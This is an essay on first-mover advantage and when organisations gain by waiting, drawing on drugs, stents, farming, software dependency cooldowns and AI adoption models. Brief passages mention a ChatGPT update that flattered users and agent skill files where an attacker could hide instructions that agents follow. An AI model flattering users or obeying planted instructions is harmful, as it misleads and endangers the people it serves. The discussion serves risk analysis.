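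In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis suspected that the existing data made pioneers look too successful. The PIMS database included only surviving businesses and relied on their own accounts of their history. Of these businesses, 52 percent said they had been among the pioneers. Managers at a successful firm could easily remember it as the first once the real pioneer had disappeared. Golder and Tellis instead looked for books and articles written while each market was developing. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories and calculated detailed figures for 36 of the categories.

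| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in the historical study | Early leaders in the historical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still or now the market leader | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The failures account for about half of the gap in market share. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 percent, but only 53 percent survived, so the average for all pioneers was 0.53 × 19, or about 10 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the gap mainly to firms that other researchers had wrongly counted as pioneers. In light beer, for example, one well-known study treated Miller Lite as the first entrant, but Trommer's Red Letter had been on sale 14 years earlier.

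The early leaders in the last column had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider letting others explore a market first and then entering with large resources.

The comparison with early leaders is a weak basis for that advice, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it won the market. The historical study included pioneers that failed, but the early-leader column leaves out every late entrant that never took the lead. An organisation deciding whether to wait can't assume that it will become one of the winners.

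Comparing pioneers with all the other brands would be fairer. With about ten brands per category, a brand chosen at random has roughly a 10 percent chance of being the leader, close to the pioneers' 11 percent. This comparison is rough, and if the records omit late entrants that failed, it makes the pioneers' odds look worse than they were. Still, it suggests that being first made little difference to a brand's chance of leading in the long run, rather than seriously reducing it.

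People can also disagree about which firm was first, because the answer depends on how they define the market. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, point out that Golder and Tellis classify Xerox as a late entrant to copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. Thermofax needed coated paper, so one could equally call Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copying. In AI, the first chatbot, the first good programming agent and the first agent that can safely change customer records could each count as a pioneer.

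Evidence of an advantage for pioneers also depends heavily on research methods. Lieberman and Montgomery describe VanderWerf and Mahon's analysis of 90 tests from 22 studies, which examined four choices that could favour pioneers: measuring success by market share, selecting particular industries, ignoring differences in firms' abilities and leaving out firms that failed. The estimated chance of finding a positive effect was 99 percent when a study made all four choices and 8 percent when it made none. Leaving out failed firms had no significant effect on its own, so correcting for survival doesn't settle whether pioneers have an advantage.

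Market share is also an incomplete measure of what a first mover wants. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that a pioneer that fails after ten years may still have made a good return. But Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that being first reduced long-term profits on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

### Which late entrants win?

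Researchers now mostly ask when it pays to be first, rather than whether it does in general. The speed of change is one of the clearest factors. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Suarez and Lanzolla found that pioneers are more likely to thrive when the market develops slowly and the technology doesn't change much. A later study of European mobile phone companies supported this. The pioneers of second-generation networks had advantages in market share and profit, but lost them when the third generation arrived.

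*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which uses data from 36 product categories, finds that pioneers do better where customers care more about variety and worse where customers care more about quality. Pioneers also have smaller market shares and fail more often in categories where later entrants benefit from better technology.

A late entrant usually has to offer something better, since the pioneer already has the customers. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer of safety razors, by repeatedly improving its products. The paper's study covered 13 brands in two categories of medicines. Hoppe reports that it found an innovative late entrant could expect a sales potential at least as high as the pioneer's. A developer that only watches its rivals while it waits may therefore gain less than one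 that also improves its system.

Firms also differ in what they can do with the time they gain by waiting. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of 171 businesses, most of them started by large companies, that entered new markets. Those with stronger marketing skills, or with manufacturing they could share with existing products, tended to enter later. If such firms succeed, their strengths may explain it better than their timing does. Lieberman now advises large companies to follow quickly once someone else has created the market. He thinks a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within it, although going first didn't help most internet start-ups of the 1990s.

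### Does releasing first pay in AI?

AI technology changes quickly and users care about quality, which should favour later entrants. But AI products may also become harder to leave the longer someone uses them, which would favour early ones. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned that competition could lead developers to invest too little in safety. They also acknowledged that a first-mover advantage in AI might not exist, and argued that a race to the bottom is less likely if the advantage is weak or absent.

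Choi and colleagues give four reasons to expect an advantage from moving first. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer can also use its best model to speed up work on the next one. Customers find it hard to switch, especially once an AI agent has learned their habits and become part of their work. Finally, the cost of building frontier models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

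Of these factors, only user data and switching costs directly reward an early release. A developer can use a new model for its own research without selling it, so that advantage comes from building the model first rather than releasing it first. The high cost of frontier models creates pressure to earn revenue soon, but it doesn't by itself keep customers with the first seller.

The value of user data is in dispute. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Portugal's competition authority that models improve with exposure to unusual requests that developers can't easily anticipate. This gives developers a reason to want users early. But Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage may be weaker when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stops helping. A developer may also be able to collect some of this data through a limited release.

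Some AI products are probably harder for customers to leave than others. A company that sends each request to a model separately may be able to change suppliers with modest effort, although it will have to test the replacement. A company whose agents have learned its procedures and work with its other software would lose more by switching. Some customers cancelled their Claude Code subscriptions when its quality dropped, whereas the emotional connections some users form with ChatGPT could keep them loyal even if a rival's model were better.

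A technical lead is often brief. The median gap between record-setting models on Epoch AI's index is 48 days. Some of those records may have come from the same developer, so the gap doesn't measure how long a rival needs to catch up. But it does suggest that having the best model gives a developer little long-term protection unless customers stay after a better one appears.

In Choi and colleagues' model, δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first, so a brief lead means a lower δ. Suppose testing takes six months and a new generation of models resets the competition three months later. If profits per month stay the same, δ is about 0.5. In the race example, a race would then be possible only if k exceeded 0.84, and it would never be certain. If the advantage lasted three times as long as the testing, δ would be 3, and a race would be possible at a k of 0.56 and certain above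 0.61. A smaller advantage can therefore start a race if it lasts longer.

These calculations assume that the developers know k. In fact they have to guess, and a race gives them little evidence of whether they guessed correctly. If both believe that k is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, both deploy early and split the market, so neither learns what share it would have kept by deploying first alone or how much it would have lost by coming second. Askell and colleagues propose correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to help developers cooperate. An exaggerated belief in first-mover advantage would be a good misconception to correct, because the belief alone can cause a race.

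Pressure inside a company isn't good evidence that being first brings an advantage. Choi and colleagues quote a letter from February 2026 in which Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". People can feel such pressure even if the advantage doesn't exist.

Adopters generally have less to fear from coming second than developers do. If a rival deploys an AI agent first, an insurer can usually buy the same agent later and may get a better version. The rival keeps its lead only if it uses the time to win customers who won't come back, or to reorganise its work in ways that are slow to copy. Evidence from an older technology also suggests that the fear of coming second is often a minor factor. Karshenas and Stoneman studied when British firms adopted computer-controlled machine tools. Hoppe reports that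 firm size and price expectations helped explain the timing, but there was little sign that firms responded to their place in the order of adoption or to how many others had already adopted.

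## What do medicine, farming and software updates show about letting others go first?

If the models are right, waiting should spare people some harm, and the chance to learn from the harm others suffer should tempt them to wait on purpose. Both predictions are easier to check in fields with longer records than AI, and either can be true without the other. In the 1980s, American patients got many new drugs about two years after British patients did, but only because the American regulator was slow. Many programmers now delay software updates so that someone else will find the problems.

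### Drugs that other countries used first

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Olson (2009), in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*, reports that in the 1980s and early 1990s the FDA took about 31 months on average to review an application, and companies launched many drugs abroad first. By one estimate, new drugs reached British patients 27.7 months before they reached Americans.

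The same economist later examined whether this delay had made American patients safer. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, studied drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 and counted the serious adverse reactions reported to the FDA in the first two years after each approval. The longer a drug had been in use abroad, the fewer serious reactions were reported in the United States.

Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, estimate the size of the effect from 293 drugs. A drug that reached the United States after 12 months of use elsewhere had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than one that Americans received first, a reduction of about a third from the average of 60. Their model assumes that each additional month abroad helps less than the one before, so we can't use it to determine whether most of the benefit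 comes early.

Olson's second finding seems to contradict the first. Drugs launched first in the United States, which had no foreign record at all, also had fewer serious reactions. She reports these coefficients for a first launch in the United States, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Serious reactions | Reactions leading to hospital treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drugs | −0.53 (0.25) | −0.49 (0.25) |
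| Less novel drugs | −0.54 (0.22) | −0.59 (0.21) |

On the logarithmic scale usually used for counts, −0.54 means about 42 percent fewer reactions. The comparison holds the length of foreign experience constant, so drugs that came to the United States soon after a launch abroad had the worst record.

Olson suggests that a first launch in the United States may be a sign of a strong application. A company knows things about its drug that aren't in any database, and it may take its best candidates to the FDA first. She also found that the effect was about as large for novel drugs as for the rest. This suggests that it wasn't just due to companies launching more imitations of existing drugs, which tend to be less risky, in the United States.

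If Olson is right, a simple comparison between drugs that Americans received first and those they received later will hide the benefit of waiting, because the first group was better to begin with. This may be why Grabowski and Wang found no significant effect when they recorded only whether a drug had been launched abroad first, and not how much earlier. AI adopters could also underestimate the benefit of waiting if developers release their safest systems first.

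Both studies count reports, which are an imperfect measure of reactions. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions. Once foreign doctors have made a side effect well known, American doctors may stop reporting it even if it is just as common. Some of the apparent gain in safety could therefore be due to a drop in reporting.

There is little sign that Americans were waiting in order to learn. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and the delay shrank. The number of drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Grabowski and Wang point out that this left the United States with less foreign experience to draw on.

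They also found that time spent under FDA review had no significant effect on serious reactions, although time in use abroad did. This would fit the argument that a pause teaches little unless someone is using or testing the product. But the evidence on reviews is mixed. An earlier study of 310 drugs by Olson, summarised in AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, found that cutting the review by ten months was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions.

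Fewer reactions don't prove that the delay was worthwhile, because these studies leave out the patients who went without treatment. In the decade to 1987, American patients waited 2.9 years longer than British ones for cancer drugs and 5.1 years longer for respiratory drugs. The drugs about which waiting would reveal the most are also often the hardest for patients to do without. Grabowski and Wang found that drugs the FDA prioritized for promising a significant advance had 57 more reports of serious reactions a year than otherwise similar drugs.

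### When the early users learn from the late ones

Medical devices show that going first doesn't always produce information. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries in the heart. Between 2004 and 2013, manufacturers could sell a stent in the European Union once they had shown it was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, often from a large randomised trial.

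European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from, an average of 39 against 11 in the United States. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier. But they knew less about what they were using. Manufacturers had published a clinical trial for 85 percent of the stents that the FDA approved and for only 20 percent of those sold in Europe alone. The published trials of FDA-approved stents were also larger, with an average of 1,313 patients against 280.

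To look for evidence of learning, Grennan and Town compared European hospitals' use of stents that were going through American trials with their use of stents that were not. Doctors were about equally uncertain about the two groups at first. Over time, use of the stents in American trials increased and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning that they worked. Use of the other stents did not increase or become steadier, even though European doctors were implanting them the whole time.

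This was because nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. Europeans learned almost nothing from their own use of stents and learned instead from American trials, which they had not paid for. Grennan and Town estimate that Europeans would have benefited 6.4 percent less from stents if the United States had tested as little as Europe.

Here, the side that went first was free-riding on the other side's information. Some European doctors also seem to have waited for the American results, since use rose as uncertainty fell.

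Waiting had a downside for Americans, but Grennan and Town conclude that the wait was about the right length. In their model, the best policy is to require trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe did, which is statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Better records of how stents perform after approval could reduce the need for delay. If regulators could learn as much from that use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 percent. These estimates are about whether stents work. Both regions required evidence of safety, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a regulator dropped that requirement.

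### Farmers who watch their neighbours

Farmers can often closely observe other people's experiments. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, used records of Indian households from 1968 to 1971, when high-yielding seeds were spreading. The new seeds could produce much more than traditional ones, but farmers had to learn how to grow them.

In the paper's model, there is a best amount of an input such as fertiliser, and a farmer's loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Every planting gives a rough indication of the best amount, whether the farmer or a neighbour does it. If each indication is as informative as what the farmer knew at the start, the expected loss after n of them is proportional to

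1/(1 + n).

The first planting halves the loss, while the ninth reduces it only from a ninth to a tenth of its original size. A farmer with eight experienced neighbours therefore gains little from experimenting, although the same experiment would be very useful in a village where nobody had tried the seeds.

The records supported the main predictions. Farmers made more money from the new seeds as they gained experience, and also as their neighbours did. But when they decided how much to plant, they didn't fully consider what the rest of the village would learn from it. As a result, too few farmers experimented early on, although each could see that experience was valuable.

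In *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, Bandiera and Rasul (2006) looked for evidence that farmers deliberately wait for others to try a new crop. They studied farmers who were deciding whether to plant sunflowers, which were new to the area, and asked how many of their family and friends were planting them. Farmers who knew a few planters were more likely to plant than those who knew none, but beyond about ten, each additional planter made a farmer less likely to plant.

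One would expect this inverted U if having a few experienced friends makes a crop easier to try, while having many makes it tempting to wait a season and watch. Farmers who already knew more about the crop were less influenced by other people's choices, which also suggests that information was the reason. But the farmers' friends were not randomly assigned, so those who knew very many sunflower growers may have differed in other ways that made them less keen to plant.

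A farmer who waited got a better harvest when they planted, but gave up the extra crop they could have grown in the meantime. Neither study is mainly about avoiding harm.

### What waiting costs an industry

Hodgson (2024) estimates the cost of free-riding to a whole industry in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*. An oil company that drills an exploratory well learns about the rock under its own licence area and something about the areas next to it. A rival with the licence next door may prefer to wait for the result before paying for its own well.

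Hodgson used records of offshore drilling to estimate how companies make this choice, then simulated what they would have done without the incentive to free-ride. They would have explored about a year earlier, and the industry's total gain would have been 31 percent higher. If information had flowed perfectly between companies, the gain would have been 38 percent higher. These figures depend on the simulation's model of how companies decide.

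If companies can keep their results private for longer, rivals have less to wait for and drill sooner, but they also waste money by repeating one another's mistakes. The effect on timing resembles the saturation effect described earlier, in which better sharing makes people hold back. Hodgson finds that the government could reduce the problem by giving each company a cluster of neighbouring areas, because the company could then use more of what it learned from each well.

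### Whose failures do people learn from?

We have assumed so far that people who see a failure understand it. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) tested this by following 71 heart surgeons for ten years as they took up a new technique, covering more than 6,500 operations. The surgeons' later results improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes.

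The paper attributes this to how people assign blame. A surgeon whose patient dies may blame bad luck or the patient's condition, and so change nothing. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon is more likely to ask what the colleague did wrong. Colleagues' failures also helped surgeons learn from their own.

This result gives reasons both to wait and to go first. An observer may learn more from a failure than the person who failed. But surgeons learned a lot from their own successful operations, and nobody can get that experience by watching. A surgeon who waits until others have proven the technique will know more about its dangers but will still be a beginner at it.

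Organisations may be better than individuals at learning from their own failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and retained the lessons from failures for longer. A failed launch is public and expensive, so it is hard for an organisation to blame bad luck without investigating.

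For example, in October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the American space shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters. This revealed the problem, but the mission counted as a success and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam hit the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing the seven people on board. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for more than two years, and an investigating board made 29 recommendations.

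### Waiting a few days before updating software

Most software includes packages, pieces of code that other people write and publish in a public registry. Automated tools check the registry and offer each new version to the projects that use the package. If an attacker takes over a package author's account and publishes a malicious version, these tools can spread it to thousands of projects before anyone has examined it.

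GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack of this kind in September 2025. The attacker tricked one person into giving up their login details, then published malicious versions of about a dozen packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The registry removed these versions quickly, after about two hours, but automated tools still had plenty of time to download them.

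A dependency cooldown is a rule that a project will ignore any new version until it has been public for a set number of days. William Woodruff, a software engineer, argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 blog post. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Eight of them lasted less than a week before someone detected them, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked those eight, and a 14-day cooldown would have blocked nine. He estimated that cooldowns could reduce exposure by 80 to 90 percent at no cost.

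The sample is small, at ten attacks, and includes only those that somebody eventually found. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply to Woodruff's post, raises the more basic objection that nearly everyone was updating without a cooldown when these attacks happened, so the figures don't show how quickly people would find an attack if cooldowns were standard.

Toolmakers adopted the idea quickly anyway. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, and Willison (2026) both list the dates:

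| Date | Tool | Language |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Dependabot, as an option | Several |
| September 2025 | pnpm and Yarn | JavaScript |
| October 2025 | Bun | JavaScript |
| December 2025 | Deno | JavaScript |
| December 2025 | uv | Python |
| January 2026 | pip, with a fixed cut-off date (a number of days from April) | Python |
| February 2026 | npm | JavaScript |
| June 2026 | Bundler | Ruby |
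| July 2026 | Dependabot, by default | Several |
| August 2026 | Cargo, in a test version | Rust |

Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, shows how a cautious choice can become normal. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) introduced an optional cooldown, which delays updates until a new release reaches a set age. A year later, in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), GitHub announced that the tool would wait three days unless a project chose otherwise. It picked three days because malicious versions of popular packages usually stay available for only hours. Other tools use very different delays. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before proposing an automatic upgrade, while Microsoft's code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours.

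Dependabot doesn't delay security fixes. Waiting a few days for a new feature does most projects almost no harm, but waiting for a fix leaves them exposed to a known flaw. One of Brockmeier's readers added that language models increase the danger, because attackers can use them to study a fix and quickly work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In terms of the insurance company's rule, the harm from delay is tiny for an ordinary update and may be very large for a security fix, so one waiting time can't suit both.

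A cooldown also doesn't protect against an attack that stays dormant until the waiting period ends. GitHub says cooldowns give little protection against hidden backdoors, sabotage by a package's own author or a compromised build system.

### Are cooldowns free-riding?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026), Cal Paterson argues that people who wait to install a new software version are relying on others to install it first and get hacked. Those others become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", often because they have never heard of cooldowns. He accepts that waiting helps the individual a little, but thinks it is wrong as a standard for everyone.

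Woodruff replied to Paterson's post in a discussion on the forum Lobsters. He agreed cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but said people who wait depend on security companies rather than on other users. These companies scan new packages because they make money by finding malicious code first. He pointed out that scanners had detected recent attacks on two packages, Trivy and LiteLLM. Some users were also hacked, but the attacks could have been found without that.

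Brockmeier reports that Woodruff had already answered a related objection in December 2025, that if everyone waited a week, attacks would go unnoticed for a week longer. Woodruff disagreed because security companies and the people who run the registries would still be looking for attacks. He also expected that some people would always want the newest version.

The disagreement is about the two sources of news in Frick and Ishii's model, outsiders who look for flaws and users who run into them. Suppose scanners find malicious versions at a rate of 0.3 a day, and early users reveal them at the same rate. Together they find 83 percent of attacks within three days. If everyone adopts a three-day cooldown, scanners alone find 59 percent in that time, and everyone would have to wait six days to be as safe as before. If scanners were already finding everything, a cooldown for everyone would not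 slow detection.

Woodruff probably has the better argument about ordinary malicious packages. A scanner can read a package's code as soon as it appears, and attackers tend to reuse tricks that scanners can recognise. But early users may matter most for the subtle attacks that scanners miss. One of the best-known attacks in Woodruff's sample was a backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool. A contributor to the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* notes that an ordinary user of a test version of the Debian operating system discovered it. He had noticed that logging in had become slower.

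Dependabot's new default could help settle the question, since it made many projects start waiting at about the same time. If attacks on the packages they use now take longer to discover, early users were finding more of them than Woodruff believes; if not, he is right about the scanners.

Paterson replied in the Lobsters discussion that, if scanners are what matters, no one needs to be hacked while the scanners run. He proposed that registries hold back each new version for everyone until the scanners have had time to check it. Woodruff agreed that this would be better in principle but thought it would be hard to get registries to do it.

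Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an attack is less profitable when fewer people install a malicious version in its first few days. If others wait, someone who always updates immediately could therefore face fewer attacks. This would reduce the harm that Paterson describes, but it wouldn't help a user who installs LiteLLM at the wrong moment without knowing they could have waited.

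### How far do these cases apply to AI?

A cooldown of a few days would do much less for AI systems. If a customer could have waited seven days before accepting each change, it would have avoided only one of the six failures at OpenAI and Anthropic that came to light in 2025 and 2026, the ChatGPT update that flattered users. A 14-day wait would have ended one day before Anthropic repaired the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. The customer would have had to wait about five weeks to avoid four of the six failures, which is most of the time until the next record-setting model. Even that wait would not have avoided the psychological harm linked to long use of GPT-4o.

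A scanner can look for malicious code in the software package itself, but many AI failures appear only in use. AI is closer to medicine in this respect. Grabowski and Wang explain that clinical trials normally miss reactions that affect one patient in 1,000 and may miss harmful interactions with other drugs, so regulators have to learn about these once the drug is in use.

The stent example shows that widespread use may not reveal such harms. Hundreds of millions of people can use an AI model and reveal just as little about its harms if nobody records the results.

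An organisation that waits may learn whether an AI tool is safe, but its staff, like the surgeons, will still need practice to use it well. A small pilot can give them that practice while the organisation waits for evidence about rarer failures.

The exemption for security fixes is harder to copy for AI. A package author can publish a fix by itself, and Dependabot can treat it differently from other updates. A new AI model may both fix a known weakness and add new abilities, so an adopter can't accept the fix without the new abilities. If the service runs on the developer's computers, the adopter may not be able to choose when to update. ChatGPT's users, for example, got the flattering update when OpenAI released it.

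Cooldowns do fit almost exactly for the "skills" that many AI agents can load, which are files of written instructions published by other people. Paterson points out that such a file works like a software package, because an agent may follow any instruction in it. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in a popular file, and agents everywhere might follow it within minutes. As with packages, moderators and automated scanners can examine the file before any agent uses it, so a delay of a few days could prevent harm without anyone having to be harmed first.

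## When should an organisation hold off on adopting an AI system?

An organisation that isn't ready to deploy an AI system can wait for more information or run a pilot, a limited trial that lets it learn about the system without committing to full deployment. The choice between deploying, piloting and waiting depends largely on how much of the investment will still be useful when a better model arrives, and on how much the organisation can learn only by using the system itself.

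### Deploy, pilot or wait

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares the three choices in a two-period model. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software. The paper is theoretical, and its figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

In the model, a firm's earnings from AI in each period equal its skill multiplied by the quality of the AI model it uses. Skill covers whatever the firm can't buy from the supplier, such as usable data and staff who know when to distrust an answer. Full deployment has a sunk cost, because the firm can't recover what it spends on connecting the system to its other software and redesigning work around it. Nobody knows how good the next period's AI models will be.

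A firm that deploys now keeps its system in the second period and captures a share u of any progress made since. If it can swap in each new model at no cost, u is 1. If it has built the system so tightly around today's model that upgrading would mean paying the sunk cost again, u is 0.

Let S be the firm's skill, Q the quality of today's model, Q′ the unknown quality of the next one and I the sunk cost. Deploying raises skill by a. A pilot raises it by b and costs f. With E standing for the average over possible future models, the choices are worth:

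deploy: SQ − I + δ(S + a)[Q + u(E(Q′) − Q)]

wait: δ × E[max(SQ′ − I, 0)]

pilot: δ × E[max((S + b)Q′ − I, 0)] − f

The "max" terms mean that a firm that has waited or run a pilot will deploy later only if it pays.

Suppose skill and today's model are both 1, the sunk cost is 2, and the next model is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Let δ be 0.9 and u be 0.3. Deployment raises skill by 0.1, while a pilot raises it by 0.3 and costs 0.1. A firm that deploys now loses 1 in the first period and earns an average of 1.1 × 1.3 in the second, for a discounted total of 0.29. A firm that waits deploys only if the next model is 3, which gains it 3 − 2 = 1. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. A pilot raises that gain to 1.3 × 3 − 2 = 1.9, so running one is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.1, or about 0.76.

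If u is 1, deploying is worth 0.98 and is the best choice. Deploying becomes better than waiting when u reaches about 0.46, and better than piloting when u reaches about 0.77.

Waiting has value here only because the next model is uncertain. If the next model were certain to be 2, the average of 1 and 3, waiting would be worth nothing, while deploying would still be worth 0.29 and the pilot would be worth 0.44. A firm that has already deployed must accept the next model even if it is disappointing, but a firm that has waited or run a pilot can decline it.

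The example favours pilots because it assumes that a firm learns three times as much from a pilot as from full deployment. Tewari acknowledges that the firm may learn more from deployment, since it would face real working conditions. If the amount learned were 0.3 in both cases, deploying would beat piloting once u reached 0.5.

The model also leaves out flaws in the AI system. In the model, a firm that deploys too early ends up with an outdated system, but that system never corrupts the firm's records or harms a customer. Suppose today's system has a 0.3 probability of a flaw that a pilot would not trigger and the next system will not have. Piloting would then be better than deploying, even with u at 1, if the flaw would cost the firm more than 0.75.

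### Why faster progress can justify later commitment

Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait in this example. In the table, the worse outcome for the next model stays at 1 and only the better one changes.

| Better outcome for the next model | Deploy, u = 0.3 | Deploy, u = 1 | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 2.47 | 1.80 | 2.51 |

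If progress is slow, the firm should deploy today even if u is 0.3, because it would gain little by waiting. Faster progress makes every choice worth more, but a firm tied to an old system gains the least. Each extra unit of quality in the better outcome adds 0.33 (1.1 × 0.3) to the value of deploying today with a u of 0.3, 1 to the value of waiting and 1.3 to the value of running a pilot.

If every possible future model improves by the same amount, the comparison is slightly different, because a firm that waits benefits only when it ends up deploying. Tewari shows that faster progress then favours waiting over deploying when

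S × (probability of deploying later) > u(S + a).

In the example this is 0.5 against 0.33.

Much of the reason to delay is the prospect of a better product rather than news of flaws, so better safety testing wouldn't remove it. A firm can remove it by raising u, for instance by keeping its data and quality checks separate from any one supplier's model. Doing so costs money and adds complexity, which the option-value model doesn't include.

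Competition is a reason to deploy sooner. Tewari accounts for it by subtracting a cost of late entry from the value of waiting or piloting. At a u of 0.3, the firm should deploy instead of running a pilot only if that cost exceeds 0.47.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to this kind of uncertainty by holding back investment. Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute the reduction to uncertainty and the option to wait.

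### What have adopters gained so far?

Most American businesses still don't use AI. According to the latest Census Bureau figures, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25 percent of establishments use it and 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Use was 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from the same survey that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then aren't comparable.

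These figures don't show how many of the other firms are waiting on purpose, since some may have no use for AI. Firms that have adopted AI often use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57 percent of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions.

More firms use AI than report gains from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 37 percent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the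 share of AI users that were extending it across the organisation had risen from 38 to 44 percent. Only 6 percent of respondents reported both a significant benefit from AI and a contribution of at least 5 percent of profit.

If most adopters have yet to see a higher profit, a typical firm that waited has probably not lost much so far. But profit is a late and crude measure of AI's benefits. Eighty percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

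S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe and found that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. On average, organisations scrapped 46 percent of projects between a first demonstration and broad use. These figures describe projects from 2024 or earlier, because S&P's research arm had already released the analysis in January 2025 as *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (451 Research, 2025).

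More recent results are still mixed. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 46 percent of AI initiatives launched in the past year were on track to pay for themselves within 12 months. The research firm Gartner (2026) found that 28 percent of AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations fully succeeded and 20 percent failed outright.

A high rate of abandonment could equally mean that pilots are working or that firms moved too soon, though it is often taken to mean the latter. In the worked example, the firm drops the project half the time after its pilot, and piloting is still the best choice. Abandonment figures don't measure the two things that matter, which are how much the firm had spent by then and whether it learned anything it can use next time.

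Better evidence would come from comparing early adopters with otherwise similar firms that adopted later, but such studies are rare. The closest is a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, which, according to TechInformed, found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. This is a reason to distrust early forecasts of AI's benefits, but it doesn't show whether early adopters did better or worse than late ones.

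A simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger and more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so these firms might have pulled ahead without it. The same problem affects the Census Bureau paper's finding that firms using AI more broadly perform better commercially.

### Deployments that companies reversed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and at one point the company had hired nobody for a year. In May, Fortune (2025) reported an apparent turnaround. Klarna's chief executive said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and promised customers they would always be able to reach a human.

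Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a chatbot for simple enquiries, then announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank later reversed the cuts. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* says the bank had found its AI systems "unable to cope". It also describes a similar reversal at Ford, which is rehiring hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that replaced them.

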